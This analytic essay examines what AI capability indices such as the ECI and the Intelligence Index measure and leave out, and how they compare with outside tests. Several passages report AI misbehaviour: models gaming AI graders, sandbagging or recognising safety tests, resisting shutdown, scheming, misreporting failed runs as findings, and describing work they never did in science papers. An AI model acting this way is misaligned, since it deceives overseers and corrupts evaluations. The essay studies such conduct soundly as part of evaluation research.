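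In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They preferred the bifactor model, which combines one general ability with abilities specific to individual benchmarks. A tenfold increase in a model's number of parameters (its adjustable internal values) went with a rise of 1.05 units in general ability, a rise of 0.52 in the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a test with a lot of factual knowledge, and little change in the other benchmark-specific abilities. The general factor in this leaderboard therefore depends heavily on size. It may still be a real ability, since larger models may really be better at most things.

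Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of the same few base models, so they carry much less information than 4,000 independent models would. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to separate a model's abilities from those of its base model. They found a sequence in which general problem-solving leads to following instructions and then to mathematical reasoning. This suggests several connected abilities instead of one, although the result depends on assuming that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities.

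Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one model family may seem better than another because it was trained more on tasks like those in the test. To remove this advantage, researchers can give every model the same training on such tasks before testing it.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Before the extra training, even benchmarks for similar skills often ranked the models differently. Afterward the rankings agreed much better, and the table of scores became "essentially rank one", meaning one number per model and one pattern across the benchmarks could reproduce almost all of it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar agreement between two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, without separate training data.

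This is strong evidence against the idea that unequal preparation created the general factor. If it had, equal preparation should have weakened the factor, but the factor grew stronger. The experiment doesn't settle whether the world is deep or contingent, because the models still differed in size and earlier training. It also measures how well a model does after practice, which may differ from how well it does for a customer who uses it without that practice.

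**Choice of tests.** A general factor can describe only the skills tested, and most indices include little or no creative work. AGC-Bench tests creativity, and scores on its tests had a strong common factor. Leaving out the storytelling tests barely changed this result. But this factor may not be the one that links mathematics and coding.

As a better check, Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual that hasn't leaked and seeing whether its scores follow the general component. They should in the deep world but might not in the contingent world. But outsiders don't know what companies trained their models on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make surprising results look more common than they are.

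The most direct experiment would train copies of one model on different skills and then test every copy on everything. If training in coding also improved legal analysis and chess, that would support the deep explanation. Among existing models, Hardy and colleagues found that those with a chat format, which usually means training to follow instructions, scored 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to an instruction-following test and 1.03 units lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. This suggests a trade-off, though other differences between the models could be responsible, because developers chose which ones to train this way.

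### The case for one number and the case for a profile

The best argument for using one number is that it predicts a model's benchmark scores well. Ho and colleagues used a single capability number for each model to reproduce its scores. This number explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the number predicts, because the same scores were used to estimate it.

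Hardy and colleagues ran a stricter test by predicting answers that they had left out of the fit. Their model with one general ability assigned a correct answer a higher chance of being correct than a wrong answer in 90% of comparisons. The bifactor model, with seven abilities, raised this to 95%. A model with six correlated abilities reached only 73%, probably because it fitted noise in the data. Adding dimensions can therefore make predictions worse, which is a serious concern for the ECI because most AI models have few scores. Five subject scores based on two tests each may be mostly noise.

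Defenders of profiles can reply that people usually choose between models at about the same general level, where most of the remaining difference is specialization. In the invented table, the general factor explains 80% of the variance but doesn't help someone choose between A and B. Someone choosing between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 faces the same problem, as their sub-scores show.

The top places on the Open LLM Leaderboard are sensitive to how models are scored. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by estimated general ability, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking by reported totals. About 90% of the models in the original top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the original top 1% did, compared with 64% of the models in the bottom 1%.

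A profile also helps when strength in one subject can't make up for weakness in another. A company that needs software to read scanned forms has no use for a model that excels at mathematics but can't read the forms. An overall score is more useful to a historian of AI who wants to compare models from 2023 and 2026, because subject scores would be based on the very few tests that models from both years had taken.

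### What one point means

Epoch AI calls an ECI value by itself "an abstract number", and percentage differences between ECI values are as uninformative as those between Arena ratings. GPT-5 scored 46% higher than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original scale from the Rosetta Stone paper (2.65 against 1.81), but it scores only 15% higher on today's scale.

Comparing the sizes of two gaps is safer, because moving the scale's zero or changing its unit doesn't change their ratio. But the ratio still depends on the shape of the curve used to convert scores into capabilities. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 95% on a test. With Epoch AI's S-shaped curve, the capability gap between the second and third models is about twice the gap between the first and second. With the complementary log-log, another common curve that approaches 100% faster, it is only 1.3 times as large.

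Having many tests helps to show which curve fits best, but only if every test follows the same kind of curve. The set of tests also changes over time. In 2024, AI companies began releasing reasoning models around the time that many new mathematics and coding tests appeared. If the new tests suited these models especially well, the ECI could show faster progress even if general ability had improved at the old rate. Reasoning models may also have been a real leap in general ability, and the index alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

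A steady trend can look very different in other units. Ho and colleagues found that leading models had gained about 0.55 units a year on the original scale. They also estimated how capability relates to the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. By that estimate, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the length by 7.6. If leading models could complete one-hour tasks, they would be able to complete 7.6-hour tasks a year later and 58-hour tasks the year after that. The gain in capability units is the same each year, but the second year adds nearly eight times as many hours as the first.

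Ho and colleagues suggest describing gaps in terms of familiar models. By their estimates, OpenAI's o1-mini was about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. This is easier to picture than a number of points, but it depends on the curve in the same way.

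## Which kinds of behaviour the indices leave out, and why

A profile with several scores still covers only what the tests measure. Someone judging how dangerous a model could be also wants to know about behaviour that few or none of the tests cover. In the table below, "touched" means that a scoring rule or a few tasks bear on a kind of behaviour, but it has no score of its own. The Arena column covers the text board.

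| Kind of behavior | Intelligence Index 5.0.1 | ECI | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Touched: some Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks concern security | Measured: Cybench, ExploitBench | Absent |
| AI research | Touched: some Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks involve training models | Measured: PostTrainBench, WeirdML | Absent |
| Long autonomous work | Measured: Briefcase, Terminal-Bench-Science | Measured: METR Time Horizons, MirrorCode | Absent |
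| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Absent | Absent | Touched: a persuasive answer can win votes |
| Deception | Touched: FrontierCode gives zero for a looked-up solution | Touched: FrontierCode again | Absent |
| Recognizing a test | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Deliberate underperformance | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harmful side effects | Touched: AutomationBench gives zero for a broken guardrail | Touched: SWE-bench Verified fails a fix that breaks other tests | Absent |
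| Acquiring resources | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Coordination among AI systems | Absent | Touched: DTBench asks about decisions involving copies of oneself | Absent |

The ECI covers more of the dangerous skills than the other two indices. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the ECI's two cybersecurity tests. Cybench has 40 professional-level challenges from hacking competitions. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known weaknesses in a web browser's code and scores how far it gets through 16 steps. By June, Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench, so ExploitBench probably accounts for most of what the ECI measures of the strongest models' hacking skills. The ECI also includes PostTrainBench, which tests whether an agent can improve a language model by training it further.

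The Intelligence Index has less of this. If the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are split equally among the five fields that Artificial Analysis lists for it, security and model training each make up 2% of the index.

AutomationBench comes closest to measuring harmful side effects. Each task has guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. If the model breaks one, it scores zero on that task. The headline score therefore doesn't distinguish broken guardrails from incomplete objectives. A model that completes half of the objectives in every task and never breaks a guardrail would score 50%, and so would a model that completes all of them but breaks a guardrail in half of the tasks. Breaking guardrails also has little effect on the index. If a model would otherwise score 60% on AutomationBench and breaks a guardrail in one task out of ten, it loses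 6 percentage points on that benchmark and 0.3 points on the index.

DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tests a model's ability and its attitudes separately. Its 537 multiple-choice questions are about situations in which an agent's decision reveals how similar agents, such as copies of itself, will decide. Epoch AI reports accuracy on the 407 questions that have a right answer. The other 130 ask about a model's attitudes and have no objectively correct answer, so Epoch AI leaves them out of the score, although they probably bear more directly on whether copies of a model would cooperate.

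### Audits of benchmark coverage

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess their most capable general-purpose models for "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice for the Act names four of these risks and lists capabilities and propensities that companies should consider. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code. Three of the six benchmarks (MMLU, Big Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam) are also in the ECI. The other three test common sense, popular misconceptions and social bias.

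Experts labeled a sample of 597 questions. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AI model that agreed most with the experts, label the rest. A question could get several labels. Five of the 22 categories got no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, colluding with other AI systems, and conflict with other AI systems.

The researchers also added up the labels relevant to each of the four risks:

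| Risk in the Code | Labels counted | Largest source | Labels for the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | Hallucination (104,640) | 642 for manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | Tendency to use abilities harmfully (1,857) | 17 for knowledge of such threats |
| Cyber offense | 1,595 | Lawlessness (1,353) | 31 for offensive cybersecurity |
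| Loss of control | 844 | Misalignment (813) | 5 for autonomy and none for evading oversight |

Prandi and colleagues report 88% coverage for harmful manipulation, but nearly all of it comes from questions about facts and bias. Only 0.3% of the questions directly test manipulation, persuasion or deception. The loss-of-control count has the same problem, because its 813 "misalignment" questions mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

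The audit has serious weaknesses. MMLU supplies 59% of its questions, and the audit's count of 115,700 MMLU questions is about seven times the size of the actual test. That count matches the MMLU download when it includes 99,842 practice questions from other sources, so probably about half of the audit's questions are ones nobody uses to grade models. The audit also left out coding tests, as well as a SecureBio test that its own survey had found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. The low counts for biology and AI research therefore result partly from the choice of tests.

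Some of the labels look wrong. The AI judge labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, which is implausible for an exam that is 41% mathematics. It labelled exactly the same number as testing hallucination. Two tables in the paper also give different totals, with 104,640 hallucination questions in one and 106,680 in the other.

The check against human experts can't show how well the judge identifies questions in rare categories. The whole collection has only 17 questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, so a random sample of 597 would usually contain none. The zeros are still believable, because exam questions don't let a model evade oversight or collude. The percentages are much less reliable. The zero for AI research doesn't apply to the current ECI, which includes PostTrainBench.

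Newer tests cover many of the behaviours the indices leave out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks of how agents behave and sorts them into ten kinds of risk. Nine benchmarks mainly concern groups of AI systems. Six concern autonomy and control, including self-replication, sabotage and resistance to shutdown. Neither the ECI nor the Intelligence Index includes any of these 15.

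A large set of benchmarks can still have poor coverage. Thirty-four of the 40 run in simplified sandboxes, and only five use more realistic containers or live systems. None is designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords a request. None tests whether an agent forgets a safety instruction when its software summarizes a long history to save space, although Li and colleagues report that this has happened in real use.

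Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for the least possible agreement. They found a W of 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would give about 0.25 on average, so the agreement was no better than chance. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between the rankings, compared with Epoch AI's typical figure of 0.73 for capability benchmarks. Four benchmarks are a small sample, but a correlation near 0.73 would still have been obvious. Because a model that does well on one safety test may do badly on another, it is hard to summarize conduct in one number.

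*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a Systemic Risk Index that sorts 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and grades 18 models, with higher scores for safer behavior. The grade is based on new versions of the questions, because a model may have seen the originals in training. The researchers reword each question in several ways and also place it in an invented workplace with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish the task.

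The change of setting affected models very differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72 on the original questions and 52 in the workplace scenarios, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 87 to 93. But the rewriting sometimes changed what a question tested. A human reviewer compared 96 rewritten questions with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, though only half of those about manipulation did. Emmerson and colleagues also say that coverage is uneven across the four risks and that experts could reasonably disagree about which benchmarks belong under each.

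Such disagreements are hard to settle because AI capabilities have no widely accepted taxonomy, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The Code's 22 categories and the ten risks used by Li and colleagues overlap only partly, so one cannot simply add the two audits' counts.

### Success and choice

The indices leave out so much behaviour mainly because their scores record success. A model that scores 20% on a hacking test may lack the skill, may have refused most of the tasks, or may have recognised the test and failed on purpose. All three produce the same score, but they have very different implications for safety.

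Most graders also assess only the finished work, so a harmful step along the way affects the score only if it leaves a trace that a check is designed to detect. FrontierCode scans the whole attempt, but only for one kind of cheating, looking up solutions.

Test conditions also remove many opportunities for misconduct. On Briefcase, a model works offline and alone, so it can't rent extra computers, talk a colleague into something or make a deal with another AI system. These limits make the test fairer and safer to run, but because of them, a clean record would be weak evidence of what the model would do with more freedom.

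Arena visitors who ask for something dangerous will probably prefer an answer to a refusal, so refusing, the better conduct, could even lower a model's rating. The effect on the text leaderboard is probably small because most people ask for ordinary things.

The ECI's use of each model's best result makes conduct harder to include. A model that solves a problem in one setting out of four is capable of solving it, so its failures in the other three matter little when measuring capability. Failures matter most when measuring conduct, because a company that gives an agent access to its accounts wants to know how often, and in what circumstances, the agent would misuse them.

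A model's best result is only a lower limit on what it can do, since a better prompt might raise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that performance depends heavily on the examples and prompts used. This makes it hard to show with confidence that a system can't do something dangerous.

Measuring a rare tendency takes many more attempts than measuring a skill. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, the 198 runs in Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66 tasks with three attempts each) have an 18% chance of including at least one case. One study that Li and colleagues describe used more than 100,000 trials on 13 models to measure resistance to shutdown.

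Tendencies can also depend strongly on small details of the setting. In another study in the same survey, removing one tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%, so no single number describes that model's behaviour well. By contrast, a high score on a mathematics test, however obtained, at least shows that the model can do the mathematics.

Emmerson and colleagues let users replace the average with a worst-case score, which counts only the least safe response to each question. This is roughly the opposite of what Epoch AI does. Worst-case scoring lowered the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points. Part of that drop would occur even if wording had no effect, because a model that responded safely 95% of the time would give five safe responses out of five only 77% of the time. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that a model is sensitive to phrasing, but it does show how much unsafe behaviour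 an average can obscure.

### Tests that few people can run

Tests of dangerous skills are hard to include in an index, because an index needs results from many models and these tests are difficult to share. A detailed set of questions about making weapons could help someone make them, so companies and government institutes have good reason to keep such tests private. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are widely used and economically valuable, and a restricted weapons test doesn't meet either criterion.

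Epoch AI gathered about 15 benchmarks for its first Cyber ECI, which covers hacking, in June, but results for some of them were hard to obtain or check. Results for OpenAI's private network-attack exercises appeared only in OpenAI's own reports. XBOW, a security company, had published figures for six models on its internal test, and Epoch AI couldn't confirm any further details with the company. For some tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Epoch AI had to read the numbers off published charts. The institute had also reported that Mythos Preview completed an entire simulated attack in three of ten attempts, but Epoch AI couldn't use that result because the scoring required the average number of steps completed, which the institute hadn't given.

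A test that only one company runs can rank that company's models against each other, but it adds no direct evidence about other developers' models. Its estimated difficulty also depends on a few models' ratings in the general index, as with Anthropic's private tests.

The Cyber ECI now adds 34 benchmarks to the general pool. It can show that a model is better at hacking than its general level suggests. But Epoch AI warns that its subject scores can't show long-term trends, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the Cyber ECI wouldn't reveal if hacking skills were growing twice as fast as everything else. The subject scores cover mathematics, software and cybersecurity, so they don't measure help with biological or chemical weapons either.

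### Why adding a conduct test would hardly change the ECI

Even a perfect public test of conduct might have almost no effect on the ECI, because the method assumes that more capable models do better on every benchmark. Epoch AI gives the slopes in its formula a log-normal prior, which rules out zero and negative values regardless of the scores.

Take an invented test of whether agents stay within their permissions, with higher scores for better conduct. Suppose stronger models do worse:

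| Model's ECI | Score on the permissions test |
|---|---|
| 130 | 80% |
| 140 | 65% |
| 150 | 50% |
| 160 | 35% |

The scores follow a perfectly regular pattern, but no curve with a positive slope can reproduce it. The best such curve is almost flat, stays near the average of 57.5%, and treats the remaining variation as noise. Suppose its slope is 0.01 and the noise is 17 percentage points. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and its noise might be about 10 points. By the approximate weight formula given earlier, ARC-AGI would then count roughly 1,300 times as much as this benchmark for a model that should score about 50% on both.

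If Epoch AI reversed the scoring, so that a model earned points for exceeding its permissions, the slope would be positive and the test would count. But a model would then get a higher ECI for breaking more rules.

Assuming that every slope is positive fixes the direction of the capability scale. If slopes could have either sign, reversing the sign of every slope, capability and difficulty would leave all predictions unchanged, so the fit could not determine which end of the scale was the more capable one. Epoch AI could fix the direction in another way, for example by requiring GPT-5 to rank above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then let individual slopes be negative. A test of conduct with a steep negative slope would then have a large weight, but good conduct would count as evidence of low capability.

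A test unrelated to capability also gets a slope near zero, so even an extremely accurate honesty test would barely affect the ECI if weak and strong models did equally well on it. The same can happen with tendencies that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model with a two-sided curve, such as risk aversion. If weak models are too reckless and strong ones too cautious, the models in the middle do best and the fitted line is nearly flat.

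The existing components behave quite differently. In an Epoch AI analysis, the benchmarks' correlations with the ECI ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some of this agreement is automatic because the benchmarks are part of the index, but even the lowest correlation is far from zero.

Adding many conduct tests at once could have more effect if their results agreed, as those of related coding tests do. But Li and colleagues found near-zero agreement among conduct tests, so a larger effect is unlikely.

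A weighted average doesn't have this limitation. Artificial Analysis could give a permissions test 10% of the weight in its index, and the test would count however its scores correlated with those on other tests, as the 5% for not hallucinating already does. But a model's high scores on skill tests could offset a low score for conduct.

### The case for leaving conduct out

Defenders of the indices can argue that leaving out conduct is not a fault. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, which isn't meant to measure honesty. If an index combined skill and conduct, a lower score could mean that a model had become less capable or less trustworthy, and readers couldn't tell which.

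The Systemic Risk Index illustrates how messy the combination can get. Its users can move a slider that mixes a model's safety score *s* with its total *c* from the Intelligence Index:

combined score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The score depends only on conduct when *w* is 0 and only on capability when *w* is 1, where more capable models score worse. At values in between, a model can offset bad conduct by being less capable. With *w* at 0.5, a model with a safety score of 88 and an Intelligence Index score of 50 gets 66, while one with a safety score of 65 and an index score of 20 gets 72. That may be reasonable, since a weak model can do less damage, but it is a judgment about risk that users can disagree with.

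The combined score also changes when Artificial Analysis revises its index. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. With the slider at 0.5, that revision alone would have raised its combined score by 18%, although the model was no safer.

Readers may not notice such problems. In a survey of 21 people who had tried the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the score meant, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent.

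Keeping conduct separate therefore makes sense, and researchers are developing ways to measure it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 8,376 multiple-choice questions about 28 tendencies, including need for power, cooperativeness and Machiavellianism. Each tendency has a scale from −3 to +3, and a model should choose the right option on a question if its level falls within that question's range. For example, a question might be easy for any agent except one with an extreme need for power. Researchers can estimate a model's level by finding where it starts to choose badly.

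The questions are still at an early stage. An AI model wrote them, and a second model estimated each question's intended range without being shown it. The second model got both ends exactly right for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. On a scale with only seven levels, being off by one is a fairly large error. The researchers checked only the questions, so they have not published levels for any AI system.

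The IQ comparison justifies leaving out what a model chooses to do, but some of the gaps in the table are abilities, such as persuading people, recognizing a test and knowing how to make a weapon. Someone could agree that a capability index shouldn't measure honesty and still object that it leaves out the ability to deceive. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing AI across the range of human mental abilities, finds large gaps in benchmarks for metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition.

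## How index scores compare with outside measurements

Leaving something out of an index matters less if the total score still predicts it. For example, a model's total could be a good guide to its hacking skill or honesty even if few of the component tests cover either. Comparing totals with measurements made outside the indices shows whether it is.

### Professional work

In October 2026, Epoch AI's staff tested whether AI could do their jobs. They gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. According to Epoch AI, each model got about the same context as a new employee, including its own Google account, and had one attempt per task without human help. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet.

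Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average, but Astra scored higher on the ECI, with 169 points to Fable 5.1's 166. Epoch AI puts the probability that Astra is the more capable of the two at 99%.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the ECI, but in November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

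A test with only 11 tasks is noisy. If the gap between two models has a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across tasks, the average gap has a standard error of about 9 points. A 17-point lead is then just under two standard errors. The list of tasks also changes. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the average leaves out some work that AI can already do.

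Differences in grading may explain part of the gap. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi says he thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and bad at working out what the user wanted. People graded Epoch AI's tasks, while AI judges grade at least part of the work on 60% of the Intelligence Index. Zvi reports that Astra and Fable 5.2 tied at 62 on that index, both at "xhigh" effort. Grading can't be the whole explanation, because the two models also roughly tie on the ECI, where software checks the answers on many of the tests.

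October's results show that a model can produce polished work and still fail. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models. A grader who checked only whether the report was clear and complete could easily have missed the mistake.

Other tests of professional work rank the two leaders differently. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. The College Fix describes the exam as a University of California, Berkeley test with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. OpenAI's comparison covered 122 tasks for Astra but 113 for Fable 5.2, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. Full marks on those nine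 would have closed the gap only if Fable 5.2 had scored below about 25% on the other 113.

The ranking of models on ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks with emails, calendars and receipts, depended on the harness. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi, but Fable 5.2 won in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) uses a larger sample of paid work, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

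Fable 5 scored only about 3.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index but completed almost twice as many projects. These results may be consistent, because a small difference in ability can double the success rate on a test so hard that most attempts fail. For example, on the ECI's S-shaped curve with a slope of 0.2, a model needs fewer than 4 extra points of capability to raise its success rate from 8.3% to 15.8%.

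Gemini 3 Pro's result is harder to reconcile with its general ability. The Decoder reports that it scored 1.25% and ranked below much older systems. But that score represents only about three successful projects, so a few more would have moved it up several places.

On this evidence, an index is a reasonable guide to large differences in how well models do professional work. The best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the test came out, and it rose as index scores did. Because the test is a component of the ECI, its comparison with the Intelligence Index is more independent. An index is a poor guide for choosing between two leading models, and the outside tests also give conflicting results.

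### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. METR also reports a horizon for 80% success. In September, Mozilla estimated that the best closed models could handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

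Epoch AI notes in its FAQ that when the ECI launched in 2025, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The Rosetta Stone paper's estimates imply a similar figure, about 4.5 points per doubling. In that paper, a gain of 0.55 units of capability multiplied the horizon by 7.6, or 2.9 doublings. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the current ECI scale, so 0.55 units is about 13 points.

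Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 and GPT-5 scores 150, so by the five-point rule Fable 5.2 should complete tasks 28 times as long as GPT-5 can. Small errors in the scores change this prediction considerably. If Fable 5.2's true capability were 171, the factor would be 18.

METR's horizon has since become one of the benchmarks in the ECI. Doing well on METR's tasks now helps raise a model's ECI, so agreement between the two no longer tests the rule independently. A fairer check would be to refit the index without METR's results and see how well it predicts them. Even that check would be easy to pass if the models spanned several years, because both numbers rise with release date. Testing whether the rule predicts differences between models released in the same month would be more informative.

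### The dispute over real-world tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Naam argued that charts of this kind greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He used data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind on how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths inside the companies. He estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

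The time horizons predicted from capability indices were about 6 hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and about 9 hours, or 33 times OpenAI's. Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, had used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI to estimate horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. By the five-point rule, a 33-fold error is about 25 ECI points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2.

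Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's times reflect how fast their own experts work, the unexplained gap could be as small as three- or fourfold, or 9 to 10 ECI points. Naam acknowledges the tenfold difference in speed and says METR and some forecasters had expected a gap, but he thinks the one he found is too large to explain this way.

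A horizon at 80% success is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with length. Take an invented model that succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 4-hour tasks, with its odds of success halving each time the length doubles. Now suppose that some requests fail however short they are, perhaps because they are too vague:

| Requests that always fail | Longest task with 80% success overall |
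|---|---|
| None | 4 hours |
| 10% | 2 hours |
| 15% | 1 hour |
| 18% | 24 minutes |
| 20% | None |

The model is equally capable in every row. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. But near 20%, even a small error in the adjustment changes the horizon a lot. Three extra percentage points of hopeless requests cut it from an hour to 24 minutes.

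Forecasters can also reply that steady exponential growth soon makes up for a fixed gap. Mozilla estimates that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 33-fold gap would delay a given milestone by a little over two years. Naam answers that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted. But four months is a short period, and employees choose which tasks to delegate. If they delegate harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate at each task length will understate the improvement.

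Naam is probably right that a time horizon predicted from the ECI is a poor guide to how long a job someone can safely hand over to an AI at work. It is still a good guide to performance on METR's tasks, partly because of how it is constructed.

### Dangerous knowledge

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) scored dozens of models on capability, using the first principal component of their results on ordinary capability tests. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

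Some safety tests mostly measured capability. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, correlated at about 0.8 with the capability score. Scores on tests of social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) didn't rise with capability in this way. The researchers use the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

The same method shows which dangers an index can predict. In the 2024 data, more capable models had more knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so a general index is a good guide to that knowledge across a wide range of models. The result is weaker evidence about the top models, whose scores are much closer together.

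According to Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra's ECI is about 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but it did slightly worse on the biological tests for OpenAI's "High" risk level and slightly better on those for the "Critical" level. Zvi worries that the model may have recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose. Changes this small could also be noise.

### Honesty

A model that repeats a myth on TruthfulQA may be mistaken rather than lying. The MASK benchmark (2025), which Ren also worked on, separates the two. The model first answers a neutrally worded question, which establishes what it believes. It then gets a prompt that gives it a reason to lie, for example by casting it as a company's publicist, and its answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts that belief. Among the 30 models tested, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest.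 Results on PropensityBench were similar for safe behaviour under pressure.

Inc. Russia describes a newer experiment at Carnegie Mellon University. Ten specialists from US national laboratories set 15 open scientific problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine models worked on them with powerful computers, internet access and no time limit, and each wrote a paper on every problem. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed a check for scientific integrity. Most often, the papers described work the models hadn't done. Papers also included figures that contradicted the models' own logs, and in 21 cases the models narrowed the task without disclosing it.

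Six of the nine models have a published score on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index:

| Model | Intelligence Index 4.3 | Papers without an integrity violation, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.5. With six independent models, it would need to be at least 0.89 to be statistically significant, and these six aren't independent, because two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5.5, which has no 4.3 score in this comparison, tied with GPT-6 Astra on the ECI but produced only four clean papers.

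GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and the two OpenAI models had the most clean papers. Scientists who reviewed GPT-6 Astra's verdicts agreed with them on scientific quality in about two thirds of cases, so a bias toward OpenAI's style of reporting could explain some of the difference. Such a bias is less likely to explain why four of the six models in the table had no clean papers.

Hallucination rates don't follow the indices closely either. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience, and it had an ECI of 166 in October, not far behind the leaders. GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59% and is near the top of the ECI.

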